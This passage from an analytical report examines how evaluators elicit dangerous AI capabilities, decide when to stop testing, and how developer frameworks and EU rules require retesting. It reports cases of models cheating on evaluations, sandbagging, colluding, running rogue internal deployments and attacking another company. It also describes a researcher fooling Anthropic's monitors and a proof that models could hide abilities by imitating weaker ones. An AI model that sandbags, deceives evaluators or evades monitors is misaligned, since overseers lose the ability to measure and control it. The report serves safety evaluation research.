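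METR stopped there even though it knew of problems left to fix. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering more help to a user who didn't exist, and METR thought that prompting the agents not to give up early might make them moderately better. The 2024 guidelines would probably class both habits as spurious. But a rougher check was enough for METR's purpose, because it only wanted to know whether the commercial scaffolds made a big difference.

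METR also had more access than ordinary users when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Even so, METR couldn't get a robust time horizon estimate because the model cheated.

METR has also begun to assess whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR thinks periodic assessments of this kind are a much more promising way to assess risks from misaligned AI than testing each model when it goes public. METR's *How we recommend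 assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what these assessments should cover, including whether a developer's agents could get away with serious harm.

The decision to stop is somewhat less critical when assessments are periodic, because the evaluators will return. But outsiders may not be able to check their work. METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

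The tasks are changing too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new task in which models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. It is hard to know when to stop eliciting on a task like this because an expert has to read each answer. Training a model on its successes, or picking the best of a thousand answers, requires a quicker way to recognise a success.

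### Checklists, plateaus and the cheapest success

AISI's researchers follow a checklist. They establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and make sure no test material leaks into the elicitation. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help. They also report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

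AISI presents the list as good practice, but it can also be read as a stopping rule, with evaluators finished once every item is ticked. That works only if the list includes whatever would have changed the result. A checklist that didn't mention preserving a model's reasoning between moves would not have helped Sol. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and it treats the more creative items as norms that will change.

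Evaluators can also stop when the performance curve plateaus. This assumes that the resource they increased was the one limiting performance. A model without a debugger, for example, may not improve with more tokens even if a debugger would help a lot.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on large token budgets, proposes a measure from economics called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is very high when the budget is tiny, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest, to get the best estimate of a model's ability without overspending.

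AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million shows the difficulty with this. Assume that success rises with the logarithm of the budget and that every attempt uses its full budget:

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

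The cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens, but an evaluator who stopped there would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach 30%. On tasks that no model solves without a large budget, the lowest cost per success comes at a higher budget. In either case, the budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker trying to save money would use. It is a poor guide to what a government would use if it will pay almost anything for one success, or to what an attacker would use with only one try.

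If no attempt succeeds at any budget, the cost per success is undefined and so has no lowest point. The rule therefore doesn't help with tasks that someone wants to claim the model can't do.

### How large a safety margin

Any of these rules may leave some ability undiscovered, so evaluators still need a safety margin. METR's GPT-4 study found an uncertain gain of 8 points and didn't settle how large the margin should be.

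Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a model of the problem. They put dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. Let y be the AI system's true level and ŷ the highest level that any test detected. In the simplest case, the tests are equally sensitive everywhere on the scale, with sensitivity k, and the chance that the evaluators fall short by more than a distance d is

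P(y − ŷ > d) = e^(−k·d)

The average shortfall is then 1/k, and a margin of about 3/k is enough 95% of the time. If k is 0.2, the average shortfall is 5 units and the margin should be 15. If the tests are half as sensitive, the margin has to double to 30.

Bova and colleagues admit that k will usually be difficult to quantify accurately. They also assume that a test never detects an ability the system lacks, which isn't true of tests that models can cheat on.

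A margin may also have to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to forecast the benefit of future techniques from the trend in compute-equivalent gain, which expresses a technique's benefit as extra training computation. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They particularly wanted experiments on how well different techniques combine.

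Whether the gains from different techniques overlap or multiply could easily decide whether a margin is large enough. Suppose a model scores 45%, the threshold is 60%, and each doubling of training computation adds 4 points. Two new techniques appear, each of which improves the score as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. If both fix the same weakness, together they are equivalent to only about a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings, and the score rises to about 54%. If their effects multiply, they are equivalent to a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, and the score passes the threshold at about 64%.

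The developer can make forecasting easier by shortening the forecast. If it can restrict the model and will test again in three months, the margin has to cover only three months of new techniques.

At least one of METR's forecasts can be checked against a later model. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR judged that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating themselves. In November it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and considered the new model a low-risk improvement. This result is consistent with the forecast, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single model that performed as expected.

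### Arguments for an upper bound

Behavioural tests can't guarantee that no technique, present or future, will bring out a given ability, though people who ask for an upper bound on what a model can do may want that guarantee. Evaluators might instead provide a probabilistic forecast, for instance that there is a 95% chance the score will stay below 60% even if somebody spends another million dollars on elicitation. The developer could then treat the model as dangerous whenever the top of the forecast range crosses the threshold. Such forecasts can be wrong, but evaluators can record how often theirs are.

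In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer argues that a developer can bound the danger by using testers who are at least as dangerous as the people the developer is worried about. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. If the contractors can't get the model to help them do serious harm, a lone terrorist probably can't either. Giving the testers more access than the public has, as Barnett and Thiergart also suggest, strengthens the argument.

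This approach is attractive because nobody has to know the model's true limit. The developer only has to compare the labour and skills of two groups of people. Clymer concedes that such a team can't match everyone who builds tools for open models, but the team can read whatever they publish, just as a terrorist could. The developer therefore has to repeat the test as methods improve and keep the weights secure so that it can respond to a worse result.

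When the worry is about the model rather than its users, the substitute has to stand in for the model. The *Progress Report* describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent to test whether the company's monitoring software would detect it. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might have to a model's written reasoning, they would have detected the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to get past the monitors.

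This works only if the researcher is at least as good at evading monitors as the model is. METR had found agents noticeably weak at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, so the assumption was reasonable for the models of early 2026. Evaluators need to check it again for each stronger generation.

A developer could also use a fine-tuned copy of the model as the substitute, trained to do its best at dangerous tasks. Clymer points out that this training may miss deliberate underperformance that is limited to one task. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the copy on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If collusion, in which AI systems secretly cooperate, is the only one of the ten on which the model deliberately underperforms, there is a 50% chance that it will be in the test set. The training may then fail to correct the underperformance, and the copy's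 low score will look like inability.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Two papers from October 2026 concern the limits of testing more directly, though neither gives evaluators a general upper bound.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimate how much better the best possible prompt would be than the best one found so far. They break prompts into units, short pieces of text that reliably improve a model's performance, such as an instruction to use no filler words. They collect units by searching online, asking a language model and taking apart prompts that another optimisation program produced. They then estimate how many units they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If new samples keep turning up units they already have, few are left to find, but if most units have turned up only once, many are probably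 still missing.

Let S be the number of different units found, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. The estimated total is

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Suppose a team has found 40 units, 12 of them once and 10 of them twice. The formula gives a total of 40 + 132/22, or 46, so about six are missing. The researchers then fit a curve to the value of the units found so far and extend it to the missing ones to estimate the best prompt's score.

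The method matched or beat existing ways of optimising prompts on six benchmarks, by up to 14%. Partway through a search, it also predicted later improvements with an error of about 5%. An evaluator could use a similar prediction to stop when the remaining gain is likely to be small, which is better than stopping when ideas run out.

But the "upper bound" is an estimate, and it applies only to units that these three sources could have produced. It doesn't cover fine-tuning, new tools, or changes that don't break down into units, such as the tone of a prompt. The formula also tends to undercount the missing units, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that an unseen unit could have an unpredictably large effect. They studied how well models can convey concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and did not test dangerous abilities.

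*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a test can show that a model draws at least the distinctions its evaluator draws, but not that it draws no others. For example, suppose an evaluator can tell a £5 note from a £10 note but can't spot a good forgery. If a model can't tell £5 from £10, it has to give the same answer for both, and the evaluator will notice. But a model that can spot the forgery could hide this from the evaluator by answering as though it couldn't.

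If a strong model exactly imitates a weaker one, studying its behaviour will not reveal the difference. Pressing the model harder doesn't help if it keeps up the imitation, though a sharper evaluator may expose an imperfect one. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone can establish that a model lacks an ability only if we assume that the model cooperated.

The proof does not show that any real model can do this. It assumes that a model's answers depend only on the distinctions it draws and that the model carries nothing over from one question to the next. It also allows the model any disguise, whether or not the model could work it out. And a model may be able to tell two things apart without being able to use the difference. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, the model that sandbagged on many tasks, but this doesn't contradict Mahran. If an agent is a particular set of weights,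 fine-tuning makes a new agent, which may no longer keep up the disguise.

### Another month of testing

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests, and leave aside any legal duty to do more. Its evaluators think that another month of work has a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise cost 100 units of harm. If the developer could prevent all of that harm once it knew, the month is worth

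0.05 × 100 = 5 units

so the developer should be willing to accept up to 5 units of cost from the delay. If it could prevent only half the harm, the limit drops to 2.5.

The calculation is simple, but the result depends on the 5% estimate. If the delay causes a loss of 3 units, the developer should test when the chance is 4% and release when it is 2%, and no evaluator can tell a 4% chance from a 2% chance by judgement alone.

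It helps a little to split the guess in two. The 5% could come from a 10% chance that the danger exists and a 50% chance that a month's work would find it. If the month then finds nothing, the chance that the danger exists falls to about 5.3%, and a second month has only a 2.6% chance of revealing it. The table shows what each further month is worth, in units of harm, if every month so far has found nothing:

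| Chance at the start that the danger exists | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

If each month of delay counts as a loss of 2 units, the developer should release the model at once in the first case, test for up to two months in the second, and test for up to three in the third. This gives a stopping rule, but three evaluators who read the same transcripts could still reach three different answers.

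The table also assumes that each month has the same 50% chance of finding the danger. If the team has run out of ideas, the second month may have almost no chance of finding it, however likely the danger is to exist. If someone has just invented a better scaffold, the second month could have a higher chance than the first.

A track record would be a better basis than a guess, but it would have to be long. If evaluators had spent an extra month on 40 earlier models and found a serious danger in two of them, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 17%. The extra month would then be worth between about 0.6 and 17 units, assuming the next model resembles the last 40. To build such a record, evaluators would have to retest models they had finished with, or let another team try to beat their scores, and publish the results even when nothing changes.

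## What developers and regulators require after a first test

The companies that build the most capable models have published frameworks for deciding when to test and when to stop. Each framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The companies wrote these rules themselves and have revised them several times, but in the European Union they also have legal duties that they can't change.

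### How hard a developer has to try

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Tests should approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, so evaluators use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The effort also depends on the access users will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should fine-tune the model first, as it did with gpt-oss four months after publishing the framework.

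If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI says it can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The second option is difficult because nobody has a general method for finding such a bound.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, set a more detailed standard. Researchers had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to estimate what realistic attackers could do. They had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so they tested models without safety training. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to explain why the model failed and check that the test wasn't the cause.

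Under this standard, Anthropic had to show only that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", not establish a true upper bound. Techniques counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without secret information or much custom infrastructure. A satisfactory result was therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledged that future improvements were very difficult to estimate.

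The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no comparable list. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds. It says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This flexibility avoids the main weakness of a checklist, but outsiders have no list of required steps to check Anthropic's work against.

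For one threshold, a test score may not be the deciding evidence. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computation by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. An evaluator could look for this doubling in the trend across several models, but not in one model's score on one benchmark.

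The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a shorter standard for elicitation. Evaluators would try to give the model suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that they also tested the kinds of systems people were likely to build with it. The company has since revised the framework.

### What triggers another test

Anthropic's rules on testing have become less specific over time:

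| | 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Tests every three months | Tests after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Trigger from a stronger model | 4 times the effective compute | 4 times the effective compute | A model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable or, if used internally, significantly riskier |
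| Effort on elicitation | 1% of compute | Enough to judge what realistic attackers could do | No fixed amount |
| Margin below a threshold | A sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts | No fixed figure |

Like the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used, effective compute expresses an improvement as extra training computation. It counts both better algorithms and more hardware.

Anthropic says it made the earlier changes partly because the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also says that new research could make details like the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer obsolete, and that the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. These are sensible reasons to change the numbers, but the 2023 numbers had the advantage that anyone could tell whether Anthropic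 had met them.

The six-month rule covered existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic measured the interval in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much elicitation had improved. This was crude, but a retest didn't depend on anyone noticing that a model had been underestimated. Under the current policy, Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model and include its evaluation results, but Anthropic doesn't have to rerun the evaluations for each report. An extra analysis between reports depends on Anthropic judging that a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly more risk. If poor elicitation hides the increase, Anthropic may not realise that the analysis is needed.

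OpenAI ties testing mainly to deployment. Under its framework, it tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A significant change in how people can use an old model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also counts.

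If someone published a scaffold that doubled an old model's score on hacking tasks, while the model and OpenAI's service stayed the same, none of OpenAI's examples would clearly cover the case, although the company promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Anthropic's old six-month schedule would eventually have led to a retest. Under its current policy, the next Risk Report would cover the model but might use the old score.

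Google DeepMind also dropped its fixed testing schedule. In 2024 it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version of its policy relied on alert thresholds, which are test scores set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress sped up, the company could test more often or change the alert threshold.

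### Acting before the question is settled

A developer may be unable to tell from an evaluation whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer can then wait for proof of danger, or apply the stronger safeguards until it has good evidence that the model doesn't need them. The second approach is called precautionary classification.

Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on the cost of the safeguards and the harm they would prevent. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having whenever the chance of danger is above

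1 / 50 = 2%

In the earlier example, a model that failed after strong elicitation still had about a 4% chance of having the ability. The developer could reasonably believe the model was probably safe and still apply the safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic would then upgrade to the next set of safeguards and test again to check that the model didn't need an even higher level. It did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, applying its stronger ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

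This rule also changes a developer's incentives. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a developer could avoid paying for them by eliciting poorly and finding nothing. Under this rule, poor elicitation should cost the developer money, because it has to apply safeguards unless it can show that they're unnecessary. But the incentive works only if somebody checks whether the developer has shown that. Anthropic's own chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

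A model can also stay in this uncertain state for a long time. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution related to the threshold, Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

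Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. The current text no longer includes the rule to act as though a model has passed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic discusses in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed one, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. It says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

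Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That argument is about how a company should respond to danger, and it doesn't make a low test score more convincing.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has no general rule for cases where the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework does require extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, its highest threshold.

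In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

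Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still said only that Astra might have reached the threshold. By then a significant number of Astra's workloads were paused, while others met the new requirements and continued.

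These precautions took substantial computation and interrupted training. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitored. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, citing both Astra and the July incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

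On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company released it two days later with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The August statement expressed uncertainty, which the September decision resolved without contradicting the statement. For the 25 days in between, OpenAI had stricter controls on a model that turned out to need them. If Astra had fallen short of the threshold, the company would have lost time and computation. This case shows that a developer can act on an unsettled result and keep testing, though one case can't show how often such warnings prove correct.

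OpenAI's precaution was also less complete than Anthropic's 2025 rule. OpenAI's framework says to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls but let some Astra training continue. You could argue that the halt didn't apply before OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls satisfied the requirement. The first argument would have failed if OpenAI had been required to treat Astra as already Critical.

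The framework was also behind schedule. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 the company was still describing the changes it would make. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader process in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to public release. The company also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet its standards. OpenAI therefore makes several decisions about a model, and a result that was good enough for work in a sealed environment may not be good enough for release.

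### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

A new test result can look like a correction of an earlier one when the model itself has changed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, it reported 6 of 10 for a changed version of the model.

AISI's May result came from a newer checkpoint with different weights, so the successes in May can't show what the April checkpoint would have done with a better prompt or scaffold. Someone who compares only the names and scores could wrongly conclude that AISI had found a better way to elicit the same model and that its April test had missed half of what the model could do.

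This mistake is easy to make because both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer checkpoint too, so a table that lists all these results under "Mythos Preview" combines measurements of different models.

The improvement may be due to chance. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate and succeeded nine times in total across ten runs each, their success counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. At up to 100 million tokens per run, that is up to 4 billion tokens per checkpoint.

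To tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better elicitation, an evaluator would test the old and new checkpoints under both protocols. If the old checkpoint scored higher under the new protocol, the first test had missed some of its capability. If only the new checkpoint scored higher, the model had improved. This comparison requires the developer to keep the old checkpoint and let the evaluator use it again.

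After an update like this, OpenAI would have to reassess the model if its capability had grown by an unexpectedly large amount, and Anthropic would have to publish an analysis if it judged the deployed version significantly more capable than any it had already analysed. Neither company can tell whether its trigger has been met without testing the new checkpoint at least briefly, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

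### What European rules add

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the models' most advanced abilities. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

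The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

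Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, to reduce the risk of missing an ability and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and changes to the amount of computation a model can use. The elicitation must also match what realistic attackers could manage and the tools and scaffolds that signatories expect ordinary users to have. This is more specific than Anthropic's current policy, but "state of the art" is still open to argument. An evaluator who used the best published scaffold in January might be well behind by June.

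The Code divides later testing into two kinds. Signatories define trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, based on factors such as time, training computation, stage of development or the access users have. They also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something, such as more training, new tools or more computation when the model runs, has materially undermined that explanation. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

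The scaffold that doubles an old model's hacking score would therefore seem to require an update if the Model Report had relied on the lower score. The Code also requires that, when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, their safety margin allow for abilities that the tests may have missed and for improvements after the assessment. They can go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable with that margin included, so an inconclusive test shouldn't be enough.

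### Whether developers follow their own rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found several lapses. Its latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations left out basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, in which the model writes several answers and the evaluator keeps the best. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for.

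Anthropic judged that all of these lapses had posed minimal risk and that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. The late evaluations may even have benefited from the delay, because the teams used the extra days to improve their elicitation. The missing methods are harder to excuse, since one of them, chain-of-thought prompting, was two years old and took almost no effort to try. Anthropic started tracking such gaps systematically. It also extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates, so two of the lapses would not have broken the new rules.

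The research organisation GovAI is fairly sympathetic to the larger rewrite in 2026. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI considers the new Risk Reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Its argument can understate one use of a rule that a company might break, which is that people can see when the company has broken it, as they could when Anthropic reported being three days late for a deadline it had set.

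Public reports often leave out details that readers need to judge the elicitation. For example, most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed didn't give token limits. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying a model, though it may summarise or redact them. That promise doesn't specifically include token budgets, the number of attempts or the techniques that failed.

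Anthropic must share the full version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and it discloses where it has redacted the public version. It must get an outside review of a report's reasoning if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are significant, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Otherwise, it treats outside review as a goal. About once a year, it commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check doesn't cover the substance of its conclusions, so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without checking whether the evaluators gave the model enough tokens.
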